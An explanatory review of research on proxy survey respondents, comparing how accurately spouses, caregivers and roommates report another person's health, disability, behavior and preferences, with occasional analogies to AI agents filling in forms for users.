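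In the telephone interviews, proxies' answers matched their partners' own answers about as well on attitudes as on behavior, even though opinions can't be observed directly. Many of the questions were about politics, a subject on which people tend to say what they think. Partners who discussed the topic more agreed fairly well about each other's view of how the president was handling inflation (0.57).

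Conversation also seems to help proxies report spending. Bickart and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Kojetin and Jerstad, in which proxies' reports of consumer spending agreed more closely with self-reports when the proxies had learned about the spending by talking. They also list a 1993 paper by Kojetin and Miller among the studies that link discussion or shared activity to closer agreement. The evidence on wages is less clear. The telephone correlation of 0.88 for income suggests that partners know roughly who earns a lot and who earns little, but they may not know the amounts. In the student study, proxies left out wage information a quarter of the time.

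These findings don't show that talking makes proxies more accurate, because couples who talk more may simply know each other better or may have settled on a shared story. The vacation experiment randomly assigned couples to five or ten minutes of discussion. Partners who had five minutes reported lower numbers for each other, but their individual reports were not significantly less accurate. Five extra minutes, however, is a weak test of what years of conversation might do.

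### Events, counts and ratings

In the Iowa interviews, spouses' agreement on more than 40 health questions ranged from 6.8% to 100%. All the spouses agreed about cataract surgery, 98% agreed about joint replacements, and 85.4% agreed about overnight hospital stays in the past two years. Agreement was 56% on overall health, rated on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "poor". It was only 32.7% on ratings of memory and 27.1% on ratings of vision, the latter not far above the 20% that random guessing would give.

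PABAK, which adjusts for agreement by chance, narrows the gap between the hospital stay (0.71) and overall health (0.45). (The published table gives 0.58 for the hospital stay, which is inconsistent with the percentage agreement it reports.) When spouses' ratings differed from their partners' own, they were usually one step apart. Only 6% of overall health ratings and 16.6% of vision ratings were two or more steps apart. The direction of the errors varied by question. A third of spouses rated their partner's overall health worse than the partner did, and 12% rated it better. For memory, 44.9% gave a better rating than the partner did, and 22.4% gave a worse one.

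Spouses agreed least on questions that asked for a count. When asked how many times the other had talked to a doctor in the past two years, they gave the same number as the self-report 14.9% of the time. The average was eight visits. Counting any answer within two visits as a match raises the figure to 57.5%. Asking about only the past year did not help, as the exact match rate fell to 6.8%. Spouses matched on the number of dentist visits 22% of the time, and more than half gave a higher number than the self-report.

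High agreement on yes-or-no questions can also mislead. About 13 of the 50 people in the study said they had stayed overnight in a hospital, and their spouses failed to mention about five of those stays. The 85.4% agreement comes largely from the many couples in which both partners answered "no". The counts are approximate because a few answers are missing.

| Question | People who said "yes" | Spouse said "no" | All answers that matched |
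|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | About 32 | 5 | 86.7% |
| Hypertension | About 28 | 6 | 83.3% |
| Overnight hospital stay | About 13 | 5 | 85.4% |
| Emotional, nervous or psychiatric problem | About 13 | 8 | 79.6% |

Spouses missed about one in six cases of arthritis but more than half of the emotional, nervous or psychiatric problems, although the four questions look similar in the last column. The difference between those two is hard to dismiss, even with samples so small that two or three couples could change any row.

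The Census Bureau found a similar order among question types when it tested two supplements to the Current Population Survey. The Bureau's *Is a Proxy Response Good Enough?* (2020) describes the project, which used paired cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they arrived at each answer. Twenty-one pairs were interviewed about volunteering and civic life, and 14 about computers and the internet. About half the pairs were roommates or friends rather than relatives. *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies to Examine the Feasibility* (Katz, Luck and Fulton, 2022) gives the lowest and highest match rates for each type of question. A near match on a scale means answers about one step apart.

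| Question type | Exact matches | Exact or near matches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36% to 100% | Not applicable |
| Scale | 23% to 55% | 54% to 87% |
| Number | 21% to 30% | 41% to 44% |

Some of this order is again luck, but match rates also varied among the yes-or-no questions, so question format does not explain all of it. Email and text message use was among the topics with the highest match rates. The match rate for whether someone had looked at health records online was below 50%, and Katz and colleagues suggest that people do this in private and may consider it sensitive. They also mention an earlier analysis in which proxies who found a question easy were not clearly more likely to give a matching answer.

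### Symptoms and moods

Only some of a person's symptoms are visible to others. Kroenke, Stump and Monahan (2022), in *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports*, telephoned 188 patients aged 65 or over and their caregivers. Most caregivers were the patient's child (42%) or spouse or partner (37%). Patients and caregivers answered the same standard questionnaires about the patient's pain, anxiety and depression, along with a list of 23 common symptoms and difficulties.

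The researchers measured agreement on total scores with the intraclass correlation, which works like an ordinary correlation but falls if one side's scores are consistently higher. It was 0.58 for pain, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.25 for depression. The disagreement didn't show in the group averages. Patients averaged 5.0 on the depression questionnaire, and caregivers put them at 5.2.

Patients' own answers also varied between interviews. When the researchers repeated the interviews within a day for about a third of the sample, patients' depression scores correlated at only 0.63 with their first scores, while caregivers' scores correlated at 0.92. This inconsistency limits the correlation between patients' and caregivers' scores to roughly 0.76 (the square root of 0.63 × 0.92), so it explains only a small part of a result as low as 0.25.

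For single questions, Kroenke and colleagues used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. On a four-point scale, an answer one step off is penalized a ninth as much as an answer three steps off. Caregivers did best on trouble hearing (0.56), pain in the back, limbs or joints (0.53), shortness of breath (0.53) and trouble walking (0.49). They did badly on loss of interest or pleasure (0.17), trouble concentrating (0.16) and trouble with urination (0.07).

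How visible a problem is explains most of that list, but two results don't fit. The depression questionnaire asks whether the patient has been moving or speaking so slowly, or fidgeting so much, that other people could have noticed. This question had the lowest agreement on the questionnaire (kappa 0.06), even though caregivers should be well placed to answer it. Agreement was also low (kappa 0.07) on whether the patient had trouble taking medicines in the right dose at the right time. In the Iowa study, by contrast, 87.8% of spouses agreed on whether the other had difficulty taking medications. The two medication results may be closer than they seem, because few people in either study had the problem, and rarity raises match rates and lowers kappa.

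Caregivers tended to give lower scores than patients with severe symptoms gave themselves, and higher scores than patients with few symptoms did. Some of this would happen with any two imperfect measures, because a very high score often partly reflects a bad day and a second measure will usually be closer to the average. But patients with severe symptoms matter most for a medical form, and the gap between their scores and their caregivers' was widest for anxiety and depression. Caregivers who found their tasks harder were also more likely to overstate symptoms.

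*The use of proxy respondents in studies of older adults* (2000), a review of 24 studies from the 1990s, reports similar results. Agreement between proxies and the people they answered for was fairly good on physical health and everyday functioning, but fair to poor on psychological well-being. Proxies generally described people as worse off than those people described themselves, especially when the person had cognitive impairment.

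### Jobs, smoking and drinking

Sensitive topics are harder to judge from paired answers because the target has a reason to answer less than truthfully. Tomkins (2006), in *Proxy respondents in a case-control study*, examined this in a study of early deaths among Russian men aged 25 to 54. Relatives and others answered for the men who had died. For the living men in the comparison group, both the man and a proxy answered. Tomkins also checked proxies' answers against records from the local alcohol treatment clinic, social security and the police.

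Proxies gave particularly good answers about tobacco and about socioeconomic facts, including work and education, but they tended to overreport alcohol use. Other people can see both smoking and drinking, so visibility alone does not explain the difference. Tobacco may be easier because smokers usually smoke every day, whereas drinking varies and some of it happens away from home. In a second experiment by Bickart and colleagues, 40 pairs of student roommates kept diaries for a week. Participants were better at estimating how often their roommate did something if the roommate did it regularly.

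The alcohol result also depends on whose answer is the standard. If it is the man's own, researchers cannot tell whether a proxy exaggerated his drinking or he understated it. Among Illinois couples who more often drank liquor together, the correlations for how often each partner drank it were high, at 0.93 by telephone and 0.99 face to face. Those correlations show that partners knew who drank more, but not whether they had the amounts right.

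The good results for socioeconomic facts also need some qualification, because Norwegian proxies missed some jobs. A proxy may know a man's occupation but not that he worked a few hours last week. Tomkins found that proxies did well on questions that avoided excessive detail, and this applies to jobs as much as to doctor visits.

### Why studies of disability disagree

Researchers have not settled whether proxies report too much disability or too little. When Lee and colleagues chose respondents roughly at random, proxies reported about as much disability as self-respondents in the first interview and less in the second. Beuoy and Goddard (2025), in *Does who responds matter?*, found that proxies reported much more disability than self-respondents.

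Beuoy and Goddard analyzed answers about 134,330 adults in the US National Health Interview Survey from 2010 to 2018. They used the Washington Group Short Set, six questions about difficulty with seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, communicating and self-care. A person counts as disabled if the answer to at least one is "a lot of difficulty" or "cannot do at all". Of the 1,940 people whose proxies answered for them, 54.3% counted as disabled, compared with 10.3% of self-respondents.

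Beuoy and Goddard report that people with proxies had 4.48 times the odds of counting as disabled, after adjusting for age, sex, education, employment, general health and several other characteristics. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A self-respondent with a 10.3% chance of counting as disabled has odds of 0.115. Multiplying by 4.48 gives odds of 0.514, or a 34% chance. For that person, having a proxy is therefore associated with a little over three times the chance of counting as disabled, not 4.48 times.

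Selection must explain a good deal of this. The survey accepts a proxy only if the chosen adult is physically or mentally unable to answer. People who cannot be interviewed because of severe trouble hearing, remembering or communicating will count as disabled whoever answers for them. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 10, so the adjustment removed much of the difference, but adjusting for age or education cannot account for why a person needed a proxy. Beuoy and Goddard acknowledge that their analysis does not fully capture those reasons and cannot show that proxies caused the higher rate. They also suggest that self-respondents may underreport their difficulties because of stigma.

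Lee and colleagues interviewed by telephone and made no special arrangements for people who could not use one, so their sample left out many of the people for whom the national survey would have accepted a proxy. They also asked self-respondents whether they considered themselves to have a disability, and asked proxies whether they considered the other person to have one. The Washington Group questions are about specific difficulties and never use the word "disability". Someone may report a lot of trouble climbing stairs without calling it a disability, so the two studies can both be right. Similarly, an agent that found a receipt for hearing aids could be right about the user's hearing but answer a general question about disability differently from the user.

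Selection probably doesn't explain all of the difference between proxy and self-reports, because studies that try to remove it still find differences. *Bias in proxies' reports of disability* (Todorov and Kirchner, 2000) used a two-phase disability survey from 1994 and 1995. Among people who had reported the same disability themselves in one phase, it compared those who answered for themselves in the other phase with those who had a proxy. The comparison confirmed the pattern in the paper's main analysis, where proxies underreported disability for adults under 65 and overreported it for people aged 65 or over.

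They also asked laypeople to rate how observable each disability was and how much it affected interactions with others. The two ratings accounted for more than 60% of the variation between disabilities in the difference between self-reports and proxy reports. The more observable a disability was, the more often proxies reported it relative to self-respondents. Elkasabi (2021), in *Differences in proxy-reported and self-reported disability in the Demographic and Health Surveys*, found a similar pattern in Uganda, South Africa and Mali after weighting the two groups to match on recorded characteristics. Proxies were likely to overreport disabilities that affect communication or require one-to-one help, and might underreport those that others cannot see.

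So the direction of the error seems to depend on the disability and the target's age, which is why a single figure for "proxy bias" in disability isn't very useful. We don't know how much of the 4.48 is due to selection. A paired study can't measure this, because the people in question are by definition unable to report for themselves. They are not a small group in every survey, since *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes* reports that proxies supply 10% to 30% of the answers in major Medicare surveys.

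### The question types compared

Spouses and AI agents have access to different information about a person, so a topic that is easy for a spouse may be hard for an agent, and vice versa. An agent connected to the user's medical appointments can count the doctor visits that a spouse loses track of, but it can't notice, as a spouse does, that the user is turning up the television. The features in the table below should still matter for agents.

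The features also overlap. Low mood is invisible, sensitive and usually rated on a scale, and none of these studies separated the three effects. Each row uses one measure, but the measures differ between rows: weighted kappas for visibility and inner state, correlations for shared activity and discussion, and the percentage of answers that matched exactly for detail and sensitivity.

| Feature | Easier for proxies | Harder for proxies | Exception | Source |
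|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Trouble hearing: 0.56 | Trouble with urination: 0.07 | Noticeably slow or restless movement: 0.06 | Kroenke and colleagues |
| Shared activity | Couples who more often did the activity together, face to face: 0.78 | Couples who did so less: 0.29 | Weekday television, face to face: 0.48 with more sharing, 0.64 with less | Schwarz and Wellens |
| Discussion | Behavior, health and income, discussed more, by telephone: 0.49 | Discussed less: 0.41 | Newspapers read, by telephone: 0.36 with more discussion, 0.68 with less | Schwarz and Wellens |
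| Detail | Any overnight hospital stay: 85.4% | Number of doctor visits in two years: 14.9% | Number of hospital stays, which was zero for most people: 78.0% | *A pilot study among older adults of the concordance between their self-reports* |
| Sensitivity | Arthritis: 86.7% | Emotional, nervous or psychiatric problem: 79.6% | Problems with depression: 87.5% | *A pilot study among older adults of the concordance between their self-reports* |
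| Inner state | Trouble walking: 0.49 | Loss of interest or pleasure: 0.17 | Average pain in the past week: 0.57 | Kroenke and colleagues |

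## How proxies build an answer they cannot remember

Proxies seldom decline a question just because they weren't there. The Iowa spouses gave figures for each other's doctor visits, but these rarely matched. Schwarz and Wellens proposed that proxies often produce such answers by dispositional inference, working out what someone did from a general view of what they are like. They tested the idea in mostly small experiments in Germany, with mixed results.

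### From a memory to an impression

Suppose an interviewer asks a husband and wife separately how many beers he drank last week. He remembers a soccer match on Tuesday and a dinner on Saturday, and adds up the beers. Psychologists call such memories of particular occasions episodic. His wife was at the dinner but not the match, so she can recall only one of the two. But she knows he is a moderate drinker, and she estimates a number from that, perhaps five.

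The husband can't recall every beer he drank last year, so he also has to start from an idea of himself as a moderate drinker. Schwarz and Wellens therefore expected self-reports and proxy answers to differ more on recent or memorable events than on distant or routine ones.

They also drew on Jones and Nisbett's 1971 theory from social psychology that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's behavior by their personality. A man thinks he drank a lot because it was his brother's birthday, while an onlooker decides that he likes to drink. This may be because the man remembers other evenings when he drank nothing, or because the onlooker pays more attention to him than to what he is responding to. People may also like to see others as predictable. The survey predictions don't depend heavily on this theory, because a proxy without episodic memories has to use something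 else to answer, however people explain behavior.

Proxies who cannot remember the events do not have to rely on their view of the person to answer. Lee and colleagues point out that proxies may start from their own answer and adjust it, or may not try very hard. Either would produce a plausible number.

Bickart, Menon and Schwarz asked people to think aloud while giving their own or someone else's opinion of political groups, including labor unions and the Ku Klux Klan, to find out what information they used. People relied on information about the person whose opinion they were giving in 37.5% of proxy answers and 14% of self-reports, and on features of the political group in 11.1% of proxy answers and 42.1% of self-reports. Schwarz and Wellens, who report these results, don't give a sample size. The differences are in the expected direction, but more than half of the proxy answers used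 neither kind of information.

The vacation experiment by Bickart and colleagues provides similar evidence about behavior. The 180 participants reported how many vacation activities they and their partner had looked up on the computer, then described how they had reached each number. The table shows some of their methods. Participants could mention more than one, and the last three applied only to answers about the partner.

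| Method | For themselves | For their partner |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a specific activity | 32.2% | 7.2% |
| Considered what the person would have liked | 30.6% | 21.7% |
| Guessed | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| Used something from their conversation | – | 28.9% |
| Started from their own number | – | 16.1% |
| Used general knowledge of the partner | – | 6.7% |

These descriptions support the first part of the account, that proxies have few episodes to draw on. They support the second part less, since only 6.7% of people mentioned general knowledge such as "She is detail-oriented." That figure probably understates how much people relied on general knowledge, because judging what a partner would have liked also requires a view of the partner. The couples had also just discussed the vacation, which gave them fresh information that a survey proxy often lacks.

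### Related answers that fit together too well

If a proxy answers several questions from one general impression, the answers should be more consistent with each other than the target's own. Schwarz and Wellens tested this with 132 people in a shopping district in Mannheim. They randomly assigned 65 to rate how much they themselves liked three German parties, and 67 to rate how much their spouse liked the same parties. At the time, many Germans agreed with different parties on different issues. The table shows the correlation between the ratings for each pair of parties.

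| Parties compared | Self-reports | Reports about a spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats and Social Democrats | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| Christian Democrats and Greens | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| Social Democrats and Greens | 0.37 | 0.46 |

When people rated political parties for themselves, their liking for the conservative Christian Democrats was almost unrelated to their feelings about the two left-leaning parties. But when they answered for a spouse, the more they said the spouse liked the Christian Democrats, the less they said the spouse liked the other two. They had apparently placed the spouse on a left-right scale and worked out all three ratings from that.

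Another possible explanation is that men's party preferences really are more consistent than women's. Of the 132 shoppers, 103 were women, so most of the self-reports describe women's opinions and most of the proxy reports describe men's. A real difference between men and women would therefore produce the same pattern even if every wife knew exactly what her husband thought.

A second experiment avoided this problem by asking both members of 20 couples at the University of Heidelberg about themselves and each other. It paired general questions with specific ones, such as interest in politics with following election campaigns. Answers to those two questions correlated at 0.40 in self-reports and 0.71 in proxy reports. The correlation was higher in proxy reports for six of the eight pairs, but only the difference for the politics pair was significant at the 5% level. The largest difference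 in the opposite direction was for liking the Christian Democrats and liking their chancellor, Helmut Kohl, which correlated at 0.70 in self-reports and 0.50 in proxy reports.

Combining the eight results gave a significant difference (p = 0.024). That calculation treats the results as independent, even though the same 40 people answered every question, so it probably overstates the evidence. The two experiments together make false consistency plausible but don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

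Researchers often treat consistent answers to related questions as a sign of good data, concluding that the respondent understood the questions and answered with care. But a proxy who knows one thing about a person and infers everything else from it will do very well on this test. The person himself may do worse because, for example, he likes one conservative politician and dislikes the rest.

It is less clear whether proxies are also more consistent from one interview to the next. In the American disability survey, proxies were slightly but not significantly more consistent than self-respondents. But Lee and colleagues also cite a 1998 analysis of SIPP by McNeil, in which people who answered for themselves in two rounds reported their impairments more consistently than the sample as a whole. That sample included people whose respondent changed between rounds, either from one proxy to another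 or between a proxy and themselves. Such changes would reduce consistency however proxies arrive at their answers.

### How much a person varies

A proxy who relies on a general view of someone will tend to make every week look typical, because that view describes what the person usually does. Schwarz and Wellens asked 24 Heidelberg students about either themselves or their partner. For a typical week, the students estimated how many library items the person used, how many snacks the person ate and how often the person was late. They then gave the highest and lowest weekly figures for the past month.

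Averaged over the three activities, students put their own highest week 4.38 above a typical week and their lowest 4.48 below it. For partners, the figures were 2.87 and 2.81, a range about a third narrower. For snacks alone, students put their own highest and lowest weeks about 13 apart and a partner's less than 10 apart.

Both differences were only just statistically significant. The experiment also had no record of what people had eaten or borrowed. The students may have underestimated how much their partners varied, or overestimated how much they varied themselves.

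The 20 Heidelberg couples also reported how many hours of television they and their partner watched on a typical day, and how many hours each had watched the day before. Answers for the typical day and the day before correlated at 0.52 when people described themselves and 0.83 when they described their partner. Many people seem to have estimated their partner's viewing the day before by adjusting their partner's average.

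If proxies assume that people stay the same, they should miss more changes than self-respondents in surveys that track change. Moore's SIPP record check does not support this prediction, perhaps because self-respondents were estimating too, or because his tests were too weak to detect a modest difference.

In the clinic example, an agent that fills in last week's drinks by reasoning "light drinker, so about three" is making a dispositional inference. Three may be a good estimate of the user's weekly average but badly wrong for a week when they drank eleven glasses at a wedding.

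### Last month and last year

The account also led Schwarz and Wellens to the surprising prediction that proxies should agree with targets more closely about the distant past than the recent past. They cite studies suggesting that people come to see their own past more as an outsider would. People mostly remembered yesterday's events from their own point of view, but fewer than half of their childhood memories were from that point of view. Memories of thoughts and feelings also faded faster than memories of how things looked, which is mainly what an observer has access to.

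They tested the prediction in their survey of volunteer couples from the community. Different groups answered about a recent period, a longer period or a usual one, and each partner reported on themselves and on the other. The table gives the correlations between self-reports and proxy answers, each based on 36 to 58 couples. Parts of the paper describe the first two comparisons as last week against last month, but the questions in its appendix are about last month and last year.

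| Question | Recent period | Longer period | Usual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books read for pleasure | Last month: 0.14 | Last year: 0.84 | Typical month: 0.40 |
| Days missed from work or school because of illness or injury | Last month: 0.17 | Last year: 0.95 | Typical month: −0.05 |
| Times eating in a restaurant | Last week: 0.66 | Last month: 0.59 | Typical week: 0.52 |

For books and missed days, agreement was far higher for the year than for the month, and the differences are much too large to be due to chance. Schwarz and Wellens think this is because the target also has to guess over a year. A man can probably remember which books he finished last month, while his wife has to go by how much he usually reads. For the whole year, he can't list the books either. If both think of him as someone who reads about a book a month, both will answer 12.

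He may have read seven, in which case their shared impression would lead them to agree on a wrong answer. Schwarz and Wellens acknowledge that they could not tell whether closer agreement meant greater accuracy. They still concluded that proxies are least problematic for long or distant periods, because the two people's errors will be similar. Similar errors are a good reason not to spend money on interviewing the target, but both answers may still be wrong.

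Agreement could also rise for a purely statistical reason. A man who averages a book a month may finish none in March and three in April. A wife who knows only his average will miss those swings, but they largely cancel out over a year.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose men read an average of one book a month, and their individual rates have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.7. Each man's monthly total varies randomly around his own rate. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, the variance of those swings equals the average count.

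- For one month, differences between men's rates contribute a variance of 0.7², or 0.49, and random swings contribute 1. The correlation between a man's rate and his actual total is the square root of 0.49 / 1.49, or 0.57.
- For a year, the contributions are 0.49 × 12², or about 70.6, and 12. The correlation is the square root of 70.6 / 82.6, or 0.92.

In this example, agreement rises from 0.57 to 0.92 even though every husband remembers every book and every wife knows her husband's exact rate. The annual answers agree because the wives' estimates are close to their husbands' correct counts. This explanation and shared guessing fit the survey results equally well, and only a record of the books could show which is correct.

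The 0.95 correlation for missed days may have a simpler explanation. Both partners would remember if one of them had been off work for two months, and a few such cases can produce a very high correlation. The figure also looks unusually high compared with the Illinois couples' telephone answers about missed days in the past year, which correlated at 0.48 and 0.40.

Restaurant meals were an exception, with agreement slightly higher for last week than for last month. Schwarz and Wellens suggest this is because couples often eat out together, so the proxy remembers the same meals. This explanation fits the evidence on shared activities, but they offered it after seeing the result.

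Questions about usual behavior are a bigger problem for the account. They are direct requests for a general impression, so they should have produced the closest agreement. Instead, they produced the lowest agreement for missed days and restaurant meals, and much lower agreement for books than questions about last year did. Schwarz and Wellens suggest, as a conjecture that needs testing, that people agree best when they start from a general view and correct it with a few memories, and that a question about last year encourages them to do both. For missed days, another likely explanation is that most people usually miss none in a month, which would leave little variation to correlate.

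### Memory cues and answer scales

If targets and proxies disagree because they think about different things, prompting them to think about the same thing should bring their answers closer together. Schwarz and Wellens tested this with the same volunteer couples. Before some questions, they asked about the person's habits, such as whether he was the type who is never, occasionally or often late. Before others, they asked about circumstances, such as what might make him late. The table gives the correlations between self-reports and proxy answers for each combination.

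| Prompt | Days late last month | Minutes reading the newspaper yesterday | Glasses of beer or wine last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Habits for both | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Circumstances for both | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Habits for target, circumstances for proxy | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Circumstances for target, habits for proxy | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Giving both people the same kind of prompt did not reliably help them agree. Couples without a prompt agreed best about newspapers and alcohol, and almost best about lateness. The prompts may have brought different things to mind for each spouse, since a husband and wife can have different ideas of why he is late. Schwarz and Wellens advised researchers to let people answer in their own way until someone finds better prompts. The groups had between 30 and 59 couples, but the published sizes contain an error,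 because those for the newspaper question add up to 285 couples in a survey of 271.

Besides the failure of the prompts, the results raise another difficulty for the account, which holds that targets naturally think about circumstances and proxies about habits. If so, couples given no prompt should have agreed poorly, as in the last row of the table, but they agreed far better on all three questions.

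The other difficulty is that, without a prompt, these couples agreed closely about yesterday, last week and last month, while similar couples in the same survey agreed at only 0.14 about books read last month and 0.17 about days missed. A short, recent period therefore does not produce poor agreement by itself. Something about books and missed days must matter too, perhaps the small numbers involved.

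Someone who knows that a friend "watches a lot of television" still has to turn that into a number of hours. In a further experiment, reported in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on frequency reports*, Schwarz and Bienias (1990) found that people use the answer options as a guide. They assume that the middle options describe an average person, so they give higher figures when the options are higher. The effect was stronger in proxy answers, as we would expect if proxies have fewer memories to constrain their estimates.

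In the couples survey, the low scale for weekly television ran from "up to 2 1/2 hours" to "more than 10 hours", and the high scale ran from "up to 10 hours" to "more than 25 hours". On either scale, researchers can count how many people reported more than 10 hours. The table compares the couples with students in one of the earlier experiments.

| Who answered, and about whom | More than 10 hours, high scale | More than 10 hours, low scale | Difference in points |
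|---|---|---|---|
| Students about themselves | 44% | 12% | 32 |
| Students about a close friend | 51% | 14% | 37 |
| Students about a typical undergraduate | 71% | 13% | 58 |
| Couples about themselves | 54.5% | 30.5% | 24.0 |
| Couples about their partner | 60.1% | 34.2% | 25.9 |

Among the couples, the scale influenced people's answers about themselves and about their partners almost equally. For taking out the trash, the effect looked larger in proxy answers (13.4 points, compared with 6.1), but the difference could be due to chance. This is the largest of the experiments, with more than 250 answers behind each figure, so it is more informative than the student study, which had about 25 people in each group. The results may differ because people who live together can see each other watching television, and so have specific memories to draw on. Among the students, the scale had by far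 the most influence on answers about a "typical undergraduate", about whom nobody has such memories.

### Later tests against recorded behavior

Unlike these experiments, the vacation experiment checked answers against what people had actually done. It also varied the wording of the questions. Bickart and colleagues asked some couples to "count" the options their partner had looked at, and others to "estimate" the number. The researchers expected "count" to encourage people to search their memory for specific episodes.

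| Wording | Correlation with the computer log | Average answer about the partner | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.49 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| Estimate | 0.17 | 28.7 | 27.7 |

People asked to estimate were more likely to mention general knowledge of their partner (10%, compared with 2%) and less likely to mention the conversation they had just had (21%, compared with 39%). They were also much worse at distinguishing partners who had looked at many options from those who had looked at few. This is some of the best evidence that relying on a general view makes proxies less accurate about a particular occasion. The wording did not affect how well self-reports matched the log.

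On average, though, the estimates were closer to the truth. They were about 4% too high, while the counts were 15% too low, presumably because people counted only the options they had heard about. A survey office that needs an average might therefore prefer estimates, although a count is more likely to give the right answer about one person.

Bickart, Phillips and Blair (2006), in *The effects of discussion and question wording on self and proxy reports*, also found that asking for a count rather than an estimate changes the size and accuracy of proxy answers. They describe a single experiment, which may be the vacation experiment itself, so their paper should not count as an independent replication.

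Bickart and colleagues made a similar comparison in the roommate study. They asked some students how many times their roommate had done something "in the past seven days", and others how many times the roommate did it "in a typical seven-day period". They checked both sets of answers against diaries for the past seven days. Proxies' errors were smaller with the "past seven days" wording for seven of the nine activities. For talking to friends on campus, the average error was 69% of the true figure with that wording and 199% with the "typical" wording.

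This comparison is biased against the "typical" wording, because a student could describe a typical week perfectly and still be wrong about last week. Proxies did better with the "typical" wording for only two activities, brushing teeth and attending class, which students also rated as the most regular. When someone does much the same thing every week, their usual behavior is a good guide to last week.

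A general view can also be accurate when the question is about typical behavior. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) compared people's descriptions of their own everyday behavior with descriptions by close friends and relatives. It checked both against four days of sound recordings from a device that participants carried, which picked up activities such as talking, laughing and listening to music. Friends and relatives predicted behavior as accurately as the participants did, although accuracy varied between behaviors. The two descriptions often contributed separate information, so combining them would have predicted some behaviors better than either alone.

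## Whether knowing someone longer makes the guesses better

Friends and relatives predicted people's behavior well in Vazire and Mehl's study, but research on couples and roommates gives little evidence that a proxy's guesses keep improving with each year of acquaintance. People become more confident as they get to know someone, while their accuracy improves slowly, if at all, after the early stages of the relationship.

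### What partners think they know

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied dating couples in Texas who did not live together. They had 57 couples for most comparisons and 46 for questions about sexual history. One randomly chosen partner filled in four questionnaires about themselves. In another room, the other partner predicted those answers, rated their confidence in the predictions, and estimated how many were exactly right.

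| Questionnaire | Questions | Thought they got right | Got right | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 10 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 |
| Self-esteem | 20 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 0.53 |
| Abilities and attractiveness | 15 | 7.8 | 4.5 | −0.09 |
| Enjoyment of activities | 37 | 21.8 | 10.8 | 0.16 |

People did know something about their partners. They got 29% of the answers about activities exactly right, compared with 14% expected from random guessing. But they thought they had got 59% right.

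Confidence can help us decide whom to believe, even if everyone is overconfident, as long as more confident people are also more accurate. This was clearly true only for the self-esteem questionnaire. But with 57 couples, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so confidence may still be a weak guide to accuracy.

Swann and Gill also compared each person's predictions with the answers of a randomly chosen member of another couple. Predictions about self-esteem correlated at 0.59 with the real partner's answers and at 0.49 with the stranger's, so most of the apparent insight came from knowing how people generally answer such questions. For sexual history, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24, which suggests that those predictions relied more on knowledge of the particular partner.

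General knowledge of this kind may also make people feel confident. In research on brief encounters led by Jeremy Biesanz of the University of British Columbia, the more typical people rated someone's personality, the more accurate they felt (Medical Xpress, 2011). They were also more accurate, because most people are fairly typical. But highly confident people were no more accurate than moderately confident ones.

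Confidence was more informative in a study by Erika Carlson and Simine Vazire, described in WashU's *Confidence is key to gauging impressions we make*. After a first meeting, people guessed how the other person saw their personality, and those who guessed badly were also less confident. But they were judging the impression they had made, and they had not had years to grow confident.

### More time together

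Among the Texas couples, people who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires. Those who had been together longer were more confident about sexual history. Neither involvement nor relationship length significantly predicted how well people matched their partner's pattern of answers.

Comparing new couples with established ones can mislead because couples who understand each other badly may split up early. Swann and Gill therefore followed 40 college roommates who had been strangers before the semester. Over six weeks, their average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. The average correlation between predictions and answers rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, but this increase was not statistically significant. A sample of 40 could easily miss a modest gain, and six weeks is short, so the result does not rule out real learning.

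Swann and Gill suggest that confidence comes from having a rich impression of someone. If a man knows that his girlfriend goes to church and gives to charity, he may feel sure that she has had few sexual partners, although neither fact establishes this. To test the idea, they asked 55 people in dating relationships to describe their partners and timed their predictions of the partners' answers. People in longer or more involved relationships wrote fuller, better connected descriptions and answered faster, and these signs of richness were associated with greater confidence. Similarly, a long chat history could make an AI agent confident in its answer to a question on a form, even if the history lacks the fact needed to answer it.

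Six weeks, or even six years, may be too short to show what people learn about each other in a long marriage. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, compared 38 younger couples, together for about two years on average, with 20 older couples, together for about 41. Each person rated 40 dishes, 40 movies and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale, then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose fairly obscure items so that people could not simply remember what their partner had said about them. Most participants returned six to eight weeks later to rate everything again.

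| Share of ratings that matched the target's own | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's predictions | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Partner's estimate of their own success | 61.6% | 62.0% |
| Always choosing the age group's most popular rating | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| Always choosing the partner's own rating | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Target's second rating, weeks later | 55.0% | 49.9% |

The older couples were just as confident as the younger ones but less accurate. Even after 41 years together, they would have done better by ignoring what they knew about their partner and choosing the most popular rating among people of that age. That comparison is slightly unfair to them, because the researchers worked out the most popular ratings from the same people's answers.

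The last row of the table shows that people matched their own earlier ratings only about half the time, so nobody could have predicted every rating correctly. But unstable tastes do not explain the younger couples' lead over the older ones, because that lead grew to 8.9 percentage points for ratings that stayed the same.

The older couples had also grown up in a different era, and their eyesight, hearing or memory may have been worse. A comparison at a single point in time cannot separate these effects from the length of the relationship. A much larger later study, *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018), suggested the opposite. It used a nationally representative German panel with 1,427 couples, who had been together for 29 years on average. Each person rated six common foods, such as honey, peanuts or tofu sausage, on a seven-point scale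 and predicted their partner's ratings.

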